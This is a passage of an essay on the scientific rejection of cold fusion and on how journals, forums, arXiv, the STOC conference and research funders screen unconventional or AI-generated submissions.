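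The expected radiation was also missing. In known reactions, about half of all fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported a billion times fewer than their claimed heat implied. Krivit (2006), a journalist who follows the field, asks in the slide presentation *The Cold Fusion Story* why the two chemists hadn't died of radiation. They also blundered over the gamma-ray data they offered as evidence, as even Messinger and colleagues accept.

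Some advocates suggested that the metal absorbed the energy as vibrations, so no radiation escaped. The panel replied that the reaction would still leave helium or tritium behind, and nobody had found enough of either. Advocates therefore had to accept both that fusion was vastly faster in palladium and that it had different products there, which the panel considered separate and equally surprising claims.

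That left the heat, which is hard to measure. Electrolysis splits heavy water into gases that carry energy away, and experimenters with open cells have to allow for this loss. If a cell runs at 4 volts and 1 amp, it takes in 4 watts, and the gases should carry off 1.53 watts. If a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it returns about 0.31 watts as heat, and the cell appears to produce excess heat equal to 8% of its input. The five groups with published claims of excess heat reported anything from 2% to 111%. Recombination could explain many of the smaller figures, but even complete recombination would add only 38% in this example. The panel accepted that calibration errors alone could not explain some sporadic bursts of heat.

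The obvious control is a cell with ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium. The panel's table of published results lists Fleischmann and Pons's controls as "none". In that table, five groups found excess heat and 13 did not. Among the unpublished reports, 11 groups saw heat or bursts in some cells and 13 saw nothing.

### Were the tests fair?

Messinger and colleagues argue that because a possible source of cheap, clean energy was at stake, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against the effect, rather than whether there was convincing evidence for it. They are not neutral, since Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team with a federal grant to study the subject, and Price has defended open-mindedness about it for a decade. They disclose this and call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased.

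They are right that the panel never discussed the harm a false rejection could do. But Ramsey's preamble explains why nobody could meet their standard. If an effect comes and goes for unknown reasons, its supporters can dismiss any failure to find it, so a rule that keeps every idea open until someone excludes it would protect the least reliable claims the longest. High stakes justify more tests while they are cheap, and the panel left room for such tests by supporting modest experiments.

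Their second complaint is that most of the early "replications" did not truly repeat the experiment, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published a full method. Ball agrees in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the first people to try it had to rely on guesswork. Fleischmann and Pons reportedly found heat with only 10–20% of their electrodes, and a well-known negative result from MIT came from testing just one. If the effect was real and appeared in 10% of electrodes, that test had a 90% chance of missing it.

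Other groups tested more cells. Six of the 13 groups with negative results reported how many cells they had run, about 50 in total. If each cell had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that all 50 would fail was about 0.5%. The complaint therefore holds only if the cells failed for a shared reason, such as an important step that none of the experimenters knew about.

That is possible, but there is evidence against it. Fleischmann told David Williams of Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, about the work ten days before the press conference. Williams's team ran 11 cells for up to 33 days, with 14 control cells, and found no excess heat, neutrons or tritium. The Sunday Times covered the result under the headline *Harwell scientists pour cold water on cold fusion* (1989). The panel also noted that when groups reporting heat gave complete cells or materials to other laboratories,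 those laboratories usually could not confirm the effect.

Fleischmann and Pons were to blame for much of the confusion over the method. *Fusion Flap Proved an Elementary Axiom*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that discoverers have to show that nature has not fooled them, and that the two had withheld important details. Their supporters also produced little evidence from exact replication. In 2008, 19 years after the original announcement, Michael McKubre, an electrochemist in the field, knew of only one exact replication. A team of engineers had published it in 1996, reporting excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C and up to 150% at the boiling point.

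The panel was not fully independent. Its members included Koonin, who had spoken against cold fusion in May, and Mark Wrighton, whose MIT group had produced one of the negative results under review. None of the leaders of the five groups that had published reports of excess heat was on it. This doesn't make the panel's physics wrong, but its agreement with the May verdict is weaker evidence than it would have been if the members had been new to the question.

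### Mockery and the reputation trap

*Nature* was one of the main sceptical voices. In April 1989 its editor, John Maddox, recommended "robust scepticism" and fairly criticised the lack of controls. A year after the press conference, his colleague David Lindley asked whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have killed cold fusion sooner. He praised the confidence of the great physicists Lord Kelvin, who had dismissed geologists' estimates of the Earth's age, and Ernest Rutherford, who had called practical atomic energy "moonshine". Messinger and colleagues point out that both men were wrong, and that Lindley's advice is useful only to someone who already knows which side is right.

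According to Krivit, William Happer, a member of the government panel, said Fleischmann and Pons were obviously "incompetent boobs". The Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger took no position on whether they were right, but wrote a paper suggesting a possible mechanism and experiments to test it. He said the referees at *Physical Review Letters* treated it with contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society.

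Cold fusion's proponents were hostile too. Fleischmann and Pons called editorial conformity "cultural fascism". The physicist Morrison reported in *Douglas R.O. Morrison's Cold Fusion News* that nine of the ten people who wrote one critical paper had received legal letters, as had Lindley, the writer Gary Taubes and Morrison himself. Legal threats may well discourage criticism more than jokes discourage research.

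Messinger and colleagues suggest that Maddox had a reason to be strict. Nine months before the press conference, *Nature* had published results that seemed to support homeopathy, and it drew considerable criticism even though Maddox had added a sceptical editorial.

Cold fusion research survived the mockery, and about 250 scientists attended a conference on it in Hawaii in December 1993. Goodstein described a "pariah field" whose papers almost never appeared in refereed journals. Ridicule had driven away the outside critics the field most needed to check its work, and insiders avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies, so cranks flourished.

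That month the Italian physicist Franco Scaramuzzi told colleagues in Rome that new experiments had answered Lewis's objections. He also reported that heat appeared reliably once the palladium held more than about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. Goodstein, who was there, wrote that the senior professors listened politely but felt only sadness that so good a scientist was still obsessed.

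Price calls this a reputation trap. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) he describes a subject so tainted that anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks sharing its reputation. In an earlier essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap*, he wrote that people already in the trap cannot argue their way out, because their reputation counts for more than their evidence.

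A field that deserves its bad reputation would look much the same, because good scientists would avoid it and its members would persuade few people. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), published on Why Evolution Is True, replied to Price that the missing gamma rays were enough to cast strong doubt on the claim. Price's essay also relied on Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a reactor that produced commercially useful heat. According to Messinger and colleagues, nobody in the field had released a working prototype by January 2026.

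The best evidence for the trap is that experts who studied the subject were less dismissive than its reputation would suggest. When the Energy Department reviewed it again in 2004, a third of the 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies, and almost all agreed that agencies should consider well-designed proposals. Researchers in the field complained that funding remained as hard to find as before. Most reviewers were unconvinced, so the review supports doubt about the effect but not a refusal to consider testing it.

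### What the new money has found

In 2015 Google began funding a search for cold fusion that eventually involved about 30 researchers and $10 million. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the team kept the project so quiet that some members of one leader's laboratory did not know about it. The researchers tested 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat. They also repeated experiments that had supposedly produced tritium and found no increase in tritium.

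Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported no evidence of the effect in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, published in *Nature*. They tested the Utah claim less thoroughly than the other claims, because they packed palladium with deuterium beyond the supposed threshold only twice in several dozen attempts. They thought continued scepticism was justified, but argued that nobody could rule out the effect until someone had properly studied the relevant conditions.

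Public funders followed. In 2020 the European Union awarded almost €4 million to a project called HERMES and €5.7 million to another called CleanHME. CleanHME researchers have since reported signs of an additional fusion reaction at very low energies. In 2023 the US energy research agency ARPA-E gave $10 million to eight teams. In the U.S. Department of Energy announcement, the agency's director asked whether the area showed promise, "or can we conclusively show that it does not?" The agency gave priority to detecting radiation, which is harder to explain away than a small amount of heat, and wanted at least one experiment that other laboratories could repeat on demand. At the start of 2026 Messinger and colleagues still described an irrefutable experiment of that kind as a future possibility.

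The best-known recent result, also in *Nature*, came from Berlinguette's laboratory in 2025. His team fired deuterium ions at one side of a piece of palladium and used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium in from the other. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%, according to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025). The team counted neutrons, which are direct evidence of fusion.

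The ion beam caused the fusion, so this was not cold fusion in the 1989 sense. The extra deuterium gave the ions more nuclei to hit. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reported that the reactor produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it used. Ball, a former *Nature* editor, concluded that the result did not support the original Utah claim.

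Another experiment, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025), used a similar arrangement with palladium and titanium foils and much slower ions. It detected fusion at collision energies down to 250 electron volts, still thousands of times the typical energy of particles at room temperature. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reported that the deuterium's surroundings seem to matter. In 1989 the panel saw no sign that palladium or titanium made fusion more likely, an opinion that now looks too firm. But Messinger and colleagues concede that the established ways a metal can promote fusion are too weak to explain most of the field's reported anomalies.

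### Doubt and contempt

The evidence in 1989 justified doubt. The heat was erratic, the expected radiation was missing, the Utah team had published no controls, and the theory required two unprecedented changes to a well-studied reaction. Later results, whether positive or negative, would not make that doubt unreasonable or excuse the mockery.

Proving the doubters wrong about the effect itself would require a cell without an ion beam to produce heat and fusion products in matching amounts, while an identical cell with ordinary water produced neither. Several laboratories, including sceptical ones, would have to repeat the result from a written method. If every fusion produced helium-4, one watt would yield about 20 million billion helium atoms a day, far more than instruments need to detect the gas. The experimenters would also have to rule out contamination. In the 1920s two German scientists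 reported that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium, then acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

A negative result would be convincing only if advocates committed in advance to a method and a success rate. If they said one cell in ten works and were right, 45 independent cells would all fail less than 1% of the time. Without such a commitment, advocates can always blame a failed search on the wrong conditions, as happened with Google's.

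The case for contempt is much weaker. The panel had recommended against special funding without ridiculing anyone, so the mockery saved little extra money. How much harm it did is uncertain, because some related work continued anyway. In 2002, for example, Japanese physicists published evidence in a mainstream journal that fusion in metals under an ion beam was faster than expected. If someone finds a cell that works, historians could judge the harm by asking whether the experiment was possible in 1990 and whether anyone had proposed it and been turned away.

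Researchers could test for the trap without knowing whether cold fusion is real, using the design Ernst's team used for homeopathy. A funder could send reviewers the same proposal to look for neutrons from palladium loaded with deuterium, and mention cold fusion in only half the copies. If reviewers gave those copies lower marks for method, they would be penalising the mention of cold fusion. A single rejection can't show this bias. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) mentions that a journal had just rejected a paper by Price on attitudes to cold fusion, "as if to prove his point", but many journals reject most of the papers they receive.

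## How forums, archives and conferences screen newcomers

Most journals refused papers on cold fusion, but rejected authors can still post their work on a public archive or argue for it on an internet forum. Although space there costs almost nothing, the volunteers who run these sites are as short of time as editors and also use quick filters. Many publish their rules, so outsiders can examine their filters more easily than an editor's private habits.

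### The "Oh come on" test

In *Mathematical Cranks, Information Overload, and Predicting the Pandemic*, David MacIver describes the most common filter. If a claim makes an expert think "Oh, come on", they can usually treat it as false without looking for the mistake, which might take days to find in a fifty-page proof. The test depends on the author as well as the claim. A stranger who announces a short, elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fails it. But if Andrew Wiles, who proved the theorem in the 1990s with a very long argument, said he had found a three-page proof, a colleague would set aside the day to check it.

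MacIver's rule of thumb is to spend no more time on a message than you could spend on every equivalent one. A mathematician who gets 100 proofs of Fermat's theorem a year, and has ten hours for them, can give each one six minutes. By the same rule, a claim unlike anything else in the inbox deserves at least a glance. His example is Thomas Royen, a retired professor who proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which had been an open problem for about 50 years. Royen published in an obscure journal, and other mathematicians took about three years to notice. Under MacIver's rule, a reader who saw the proof as a rarity would have looked at it, but one who classed it with other strangers' solutions to famous problems would have deleted it.

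MacIver compares the test with the first sorting of job applications. The employer reads the CVs, telephones the promising applicants and interviews a few of them to decide whom to hire. The interviewer will find out if a poor candidate gets through, but nobody learns about a good candidate whose CV was rejected. MacIver suggests passing a few rejected applicants, chosen at random, to the next stage, though he has never seen an employer do it.

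This audit would work much better for job applications than for crank letters. If one in ten rejected applicants could do the job, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. The editor in the earlier arithmetic would probably have learned very little from the same audit.

### Checklists for cranks

Some experts have written down what makes them scornful of a new theory. In 1998 the mathematical physicist John Baez published, partly as a joke, a "crackpot index" for scoring potentially revolutionary contributions to physics. Authors start with −5 points. They gain 5 for each word in capital letters, 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory that makes no testable predictions.

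Ten years later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. The quickest to check is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. Others require knowledge of the field, such as noticing that the method would also prove something false. For example, if an argument that computers can't solve a certain kind of puzzle quickly also applies to an easier puzzle that they do solve quickly, a reader can tell the argument is wrong without finding the mistake.

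These checks take minutes, and authors can't appeal because the reader just stops reading without giving an official verdict. The checks vary a lot in quality. A conflict with a known result is better evidence of a bad argument than capital letters, which reflect the author's manners. Baez's 40 points for complaining of persecution also penalise the occasional author who has really suffered it.

I have seen nobody test how often such lists reject correct work.

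The closest thing to a discussion of it is in the comments on *What is bunk?*, an essay by SarahC on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. One commenter proposed ignoring anyone who can't describe the accepted view they want to replace. Another asked for evidence that people who pass this test are more often right. The first replied that he couldn't think of anyone who had convinced a field without knowing its language. That suggests knowing the language helps people persuade a field, but it doesn't show that they are more often right.

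### Personal theories on forums

Physics Forums, a large discussion site, does not let members promote their own theories. Its moderators accept ideas that come from a textbook or refereed journal, so in practice members must publish a new theory in one before discussing it on the site. Peter Donis argues in *Why Won't You Look at My New Theory?* that even people who have studied a subject rarely have a new idea worth considering, but that they can discard most of their bad ones without taking up anyone else's time. He thinks an expert can usually tell from a single post whether its author knows the field.

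One critic replied that storage is cheap, and that self-taught people may understand a subject but lack the manners of those with a formal education. He wanted the forum to leave their posts up, arguing that people who were ignored would get bored and leave. Donis answered that the posts would still be there, making the useful ones harder to find. The site had tried a separate section for outsiders' theories some years earlier. Another member said it attracted people who would not listen to criticism and then spread into the other sections.

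LessWrong's moderators check new members' first posts and make the rejected ones public. By one rejected author's paraphrase, they told him that his post had "yellow flags", that speculative theories took too long to evaluate, and that most similar ones had been wrong. They would reconsider if he participated more widely on the site.

The author called this reasonable but said it confused "difficult to evaluate" with "likely incorrect". But the message, as he reports it, gave these as separate reasons, and both matter when deciding whether an idea is worth the time to examine. He also asked whether Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems would have survived such moderation. They probably would have, because Gödel wrote in the notation of his field and John von Neumann saw the importance of the work almost at once. Ramanujan is a better example for his case. The author proposed a limited space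 for half-formed ideas, which is close to what Physics Forums had tried.

### Who should do the work first

The same question came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. A member complained on behalf of an independent researcher who argued that lastingly safe general AI is impossible, like a perpetual-motion machine. An established researcher had skimmed an overview and judged it "crankery". The member said that insiders receive so many poor messages from outsiders that they are especially likely to discard a good one, and listed biases that might explain the reaction, including the bandwagon effect.

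Another member replied that anyone can produce such explanations, whoever is right. The community's faults could explain why it neglects a great advance, or the author's faults could explain his confidence in worthless work. He agreed that a community can set its standards too high and miss good work, or too low and waste its experts' time. But he said that protests from the people it screens out seldom change those standards, so they would do better to present their arguments. The first member said they would present theirs gradually, because readers needed time to learn the definitions.

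The reply is good advice, but it doesn't show that the standard was set at the right level, nor does the list of biases show that it was wrong, since the list could be applied to any rejected idea. The outsider and the insiders disagreed about who should spend time first. The outsider wanted the insiders to read the argument patiently before they could tell it was worth the effort, and the insiders wanted a reason to start reading.

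SarahC points out that if everyone waits like this, the field's rejection of an idea stops being informative. Outsiders trust a scientific consensus because they assume some scientists have looked into the rejected claims, but each scientist would rather leave that job to someone else, and may look like a crank for doing it. A commenter added that there is no "court of crackpot appeal" where someone who is right can prove it.

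### Fluent papers at arXiv

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded the archive in 1991, and it holds nearly three million papers. Volunteer moderators who are experts in their subjects decide whether each submission belongs. Ginsparg described their method to Singh (2025) as "the one look approximation to peer review". A moderator skimmed ten or fifteen abstracts a day for signs that an author did not know the field, such as claiming that Einstein was wrong without mentioning work that had already answered that claim.

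Screening papers by how well they are written relied on good writing being hard to fake. Suppose half of 1,000 submissions come from competent authors, and 90% of those are well written, compared with 20% of the other half. A moderator who accepts only the well-written papers takes 550, and 82% of them are by competent authors. If a language model lets everyone write well, the same moderator accepts all 1,000, and the share by competent authors falls to 50%.

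While on a hiking trail, Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. He supplied no technical content, but in under five minutes he had a complete paper in a form of TeX, with figures and references. The chatbot also told him to register with a university email address, because arXiv treated that as a mark of credibility. Ginsparg says each paragraph of such a paper may look reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone follows the logic. Aaronson's quickest sign of a bad paper, that it isn't written in TeX, is therefore now nearly useless, as is Baez's check for words in capital letters. The signs that concern the argument itself still work, but they take longer to check.

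*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and scores each abstract for complexity by the length of its sentences and words. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among papers with them. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The AI detector misses text that an author has edited heavily, so the result may mostly reflect careless users. The data also predate much better models.

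Kusumegi and colleagues worried that editors who could no longer trust the prose would rely on the author's pedigree instead. arXiv has since moved partly in that direction, through changes described by Gault (2026) and CERN Courier (2026).

| Date | Who is affected | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Authors of review articles and position papers in computer science | A journal or conference must accept the paper first |
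| January 2026 | First-time authors | A university email address is no longer enough, and an established author must endorse them |
| May 2026 | Authors who leave clear traces of unchecked AI text, such as invented references | A one-year ban, followed in some cases by a requirement of peer review |
| October 2026 | Everyone | Two new submissions a month, and three active at once |

Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the January rule was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). *Math Endorsement* describes an exception for mathematics, where authors may get automatic approval if they have a university address and have already co-authored a paper on arXiv.

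Endorsers only have to check that an author knows the basic facts of the field and that the work connects with current research, not that the paper is correct. An author needs just one endorsement, so this stage is a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. If each endorser would independently say yes to a good outsider 20% of the time, asking five gives a 67% chance of endorsement. Ramanujan reached Hardy in roughly this way. But some of the work has moved from moderators to endorsers, who need their own filters. Monperrus, who gets more requests because of generative AI, starts by asking for a verified LinkedIn profile. This screens out false identities, but it also excludes people who don't use LinkedIn.

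arXiv's October cap ignores content. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls it a stopgap. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers, so good ones can wait days or weeks. Submissions rose to 42,152 in the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, but one month is too little to judge the policy.

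The biologist Prachee Avasthi, writing the day after the cap began, objects that it mostly misses the people who cause the trouble (Avasthi 2026). It counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so a paper mill can rotate its submitters, while a laboratory with three finished papers has to wait. Her other objection, which matters more for unconventional ideas, is that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, so an author with a safe paper and a strange one has a reason to hold back the strange one. Someone who writes one odd paper a year loses nothing, and gains if the moderators have more time to read it.

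Authors can appeal arXiv's moderation decisions. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, most appeals take up to two weeks, a denial is final, and arXiv gives no detailed feedback. It sometimes requires acceptance by a journal before it will consider an appeal. One author who got that answer within about a day complained that it is hard to argue against a rejection that comes without arguments. Ulrike Hahn was told that a submission lacked "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn (2026) replies that other scientists are supposed to judge this after a preprint appears. She is right about the purpose of preprints, but her argument assumes that somebody has time to read them all.

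### The STOC 2027 rules

Another problem for conferences is that a paper may now be correct even if its authors don't understand it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. Its committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and that people who do this could not answer basic questions after a talk.

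For 2027, STOC's committee limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public, with authors' names on them. The *Call for Papers* originally required authors to post each paper on arXiv, which now limits each person to two submissions a month. According to a later explanation, the organisers post the papers themselves. Authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception to any rule.

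Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Watching all of them once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each of the 99 committee members, but reviewers don't have to watch. Most of the work falls on authors, and it is small for someone who understands the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. The committee has deliberately accepted the risk of rejecting correct and valuable proofs this way. A computer can check some proofs, but that would not show whether the author can discuss them.

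Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), expects the video to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He worries that it will count against non-native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit may hurt students with prolific advisers. Naming the authors also brings back the risk of favouring famous institutions, which STOC had reduced since 2023 by hiding names.

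The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new rules. The conference lists 1,665 submissions. Nobody can tell how many submissions the rules deterred, or whether any of them were good.

### Counting the false rejections

None of these communities seems to have published an estimate of how much good work it turns away. arXiv's rejection rate has climbed since 2023, and Ginsparg says that new submitters account for most of the increase, but either a flood of bad papers or an overly strict filter would raise the rate.

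arXiv could get a rough figure from its own files. It tells some authors to come back once a journal has accepted their paper, so it could count how many do. That would miss authors who gave up, and journals also accept wrong papers, but it would be a start. Anyone could do something similar for LessWrong by asking specialists to read a random sample of the rejected posts alongside some accepted ones, with the moderators' decisions hidden. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Because the submissions are public, outsiders will be able to follow the rejected papers for years, though they will need the committee's help to learn which ones failed because of the talk.

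## Trials of other ways to filter

arXiv and STOC dealt with the flood of submissions mainly by asking more of authors, which does little for a good idea that reviewers misjudge. Some funders have tried to recover such ideas by changing how they combine reviewers' opinions, or by no longer ranking the proposals near the cutoff. They have seldom set up a comparison group, so most of the evidence about these schemes is indirect.

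### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It is meant to save good proposals that are rejected because panels average their scores. A proposal that one reviewer loves and two dislike usually ranks behind one that all three find acceptable. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the golden ticket is a polyarchy, a system in which one person's approval is enough, but with a limit on approvals so that a lenient reviewer can't let everything through.

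The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one such vote since 2017. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) reports that tickets decide 15% of the budget, and that the programme gave 51 researchers a total of 100 million kroner ($14.3 million) in 2022. About half of the proposals funded through a ticket would have been rejected based on their scores alone. At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, which has also used tickets, all of the proposals funded this way would have been rejected.

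These figures show that tickets change who gets the money, but not that the new choices are better. Villum also hid applicants' names from reviewers, so a good result would be hard to attribute to the tickets. The NSF described its own ticket in 2023 and proposes trials in its 2027 budget request.

Whether a lone supporter deserves attention depends on why the reviewers disagree. Suppose, in Cortes and Lawrence's model of review scores, that we correct for leniency and that the reviewers' private opinions are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. The average then contains all the information about quality in the scores, so a proposal with scores of 8, 4 and 3 has the same expected quality as one with three 5s. Using a ticket on the first proposal because of its 8 would mean choosing it on the basis of noise. A ticket makes sense if the reviewers differ in what they know,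 for example if only the one who gave the 8 has ever used the proposed method.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, looked for this kind of extra knowledge in the public records of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. The data cover 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared several rules for choosing which of them to rescue, where each rule could rescue a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted. To measure lone support, Wang took the gap between a paper's two highest scores and removed the part that its average score and number of reviewers could predict. The outcome measure was each paper's citation percentile after two years, compared with other submissions from the same year.

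| Rule for rescuing rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 points higher | 4.11 to 8.66 higher |
| Highest single score | 5.61 points higher | 3.59 to 8.47 higher |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 points higher | 0.26 lower to 4.29 higher |
| One unusually strong supporter | 1.12 points lower | 3.58 lower to 1.02 higher |

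Ranking papers by their average score beat ranking them by one strong supporter by 7.75 points (interval 4.35 to 11.09), and ranking by one strong supporter did about as well as a lottery. Wang also matched pairs of papers with the same average, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation data, the papers with such a reviewer did only 0.17 points better.

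This is good evidence that one high score among low ones isn't a sign of an overlooked success. But the gap of 7.75 points probably overstates the case against real tickets, because the rule tested deliberately ignores a paper's average. A reviewer with one ticket would be more likely to use it on a favourite. The closest rule to that is choosing papers by their highest single score, which trailed choosing by average by only about one point. Wang also notes that reviewers might use a ticket because of something they know but did not express in their scores.

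Citations are a poor measure of what tickets are meant to achieve. In Wang's comparison, each rule rescued 686 papers. Citation percentiles stop at 100, so replacing a middling paper with one that transformed its field would raise the average by only about 0.07 points. Two years of citations is also too short a period, since the most novel papers of 2001 collected citations more slowly than ordinary ones and overtook them only later. The people who cite a paper also tend to share the beliefs of those who rejected it. Wang accepts that average results don't measure rare breakthroughs, and could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers. A funder could run a better test by funding a random half of the proposals that reviewers chose for tickets, then following both halves for fifteen years or more.

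A funder with money for a few extra projects can lower the cutoff without using tickets. The NIH's heart, lung and blood institute used part of the 2009 stimulus to do this, funding 165 grants below its usual cutoff as well as 458 above it. According to Wang, the two groups had a similar citation impact per million dollars. Across the NIH, stimulus grants had produced fewer hits than ordinary ones. The heart institute's extra grants were shorter and smaller, which puts them at a disadvantage in a comparison per grant but not per dollar. A sample of 165 may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference.

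### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws at random among those that pass. Some funders also fund the best proposals outright and draw only among those in the middle. The aim is to stop panels from treating tiny differences in score as differences in quality, because prejudice can easily influence such close decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence's figures indicate that, with three reviewers per paper and the same assumptions as before, a paper whose average score is a tenth of a point higher than another's is the better paper only about 54% of the time. With a gap of a full point, this rises to about 83%. A funder that picks by lottery among proposals with nearly equal scores therefore gives up almost no quality, but gives up more as it widens the range of scores included.

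Grant panels have the same problem. Wang describes an Australian study in which Graves and colleagues resampled reviewers' scores for 2,705 applications to imitate the decisions of other panels. Of the 620 grants that won funding, 59% failed in some of the simulated panels. That includes grants that failed only rarely, so it does not mean that luck decided 59% of the awards. Only 9% of all the applications won funding every time.

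The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a random number generator since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants for unconventional ideas, after reviewers have checked the proposals. Stephan and Franzoni put the number of grants at four a year. In a survey, applicants favoured random selection by about two to one, though scientists who dislike lotteries may not have applied. Scientists in general reject a pure lottery but accept one after peer review. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots in a postdoctoral programme, but only among proposals ranked in the middle.

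There is much less evidence about what lottery winners achieve. Stephan and Franzoni wrote in 2023 that virtually no experiments had tested whether partial lotteries support riskier research. The lottery studies that Wang discussed in 2026 concern scientists' opinions and the design of the draw. Wang's comparison comes closest to outcome data, and it favours ranking by average score over drawing lots. But Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, while funders draw among proposals that have passed a check. Ranking should have a smaller advantage among proposals that are closer in quality.

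Stephan and Franzoni argue that a random draw among mid-ranked projects should help risky ones. Some projects in the middle of a ranking received average marks from every reviewer, while others received both high and low marks. When a panel discusses them, firm opponents can get a divisive project rejected, whereas a draw gives it the same chance as one that everyone rated average.

That only helps proposals that reach the draw. If reviewers pass 60% of good conventional proposals and 10% of good odd ones, the conventional ones are still six times as likely to win a lottery among those that pass. Applicants who pass review but lose the draw can enter again, and each draw is independent. With a one-in-four chance each year, a proposal has a 76% chance of winning within five years. Under a fixed ranking, a proposal that every panel places just below the funding line never wins.

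### Discretion and patience

Declaring that a programme is for risky research doesn't seem to be enough to ensure that it funds such research. The European Research Council exists to fund high-risk, high-reward work, yet Stephan and Franzoni report that early-career applicants with a record of novel research were less likely to win its grants than those without one. They found no such difference among senior applicants. They blame the use of a single overall score, which lets doubts about feasibility outweigh everything else.

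One proposal is to ask reviewers for a project's value if it succeeds and its probability of success, then rank projects by the product of the two. A project worth 100 with a 5% chance would score 5, ahead of a project worth 4 with a 90% chance, which would score 3.6. Nobody had tried this in peer review when it was proposed. The ranking depends on a probability that reviewers can hardly estimate. If the risky project's chance is really 1%, it scores only 1 and falls below the safer one.

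Another approach is to let one person decide. At ARPA-E, the American energy agency that later funded cold fusion experiments, programme directors choose projects after reading the reviews. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), whose study Wang summarises, found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The projects they chose showed no significant loss in short-term performance.

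This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that directors choose better than a panel would have with the same money, and short-term performance is a poor guide to breakthroughs. In Wang's conference data, disagreement alone predicted citations only weakly, so if directors do choose well, they are probably using more than the spread of scores. The drawback is that there are no other reviewers to offset a director's prejudices. An agency can limit that by employing several directors with different backgrounds, so that an applicant rejected by one can try another.

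A funder can also choose people and then leave them alone. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports biomedical scientists for longer than an ordinary NIH grant does and doesn't demand early results. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared its investigators with similar scientists who had NIH grants. The Hughes investigators used more novel keywords and produced more hits but also more flops, as we would expect if they took more risks.

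The comparison can't show which feature of the funding mattered. The institute may also pick people who are already bolder than colleagues with similar past records, a difference the matching would miss. And because it selects on past achievement, its patience protects the strange ideas of eminent scientists but not those of unknown ones.

In *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, Azoulay (2023) suggested four experiments to separate the effects of these features. In each, the NIH would make a change for randomly chosen grant holders or panels.

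| Change | Money needed | Burden on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Announce early that renewal applications must contain no preliminary data | Low | Significant |
| Extend the grant by one to five years | High | Low |
| Let panel members vote with different strengths | Low | Intermediate |
| Stop asking for yearly progress reports | Low | Fairly low |

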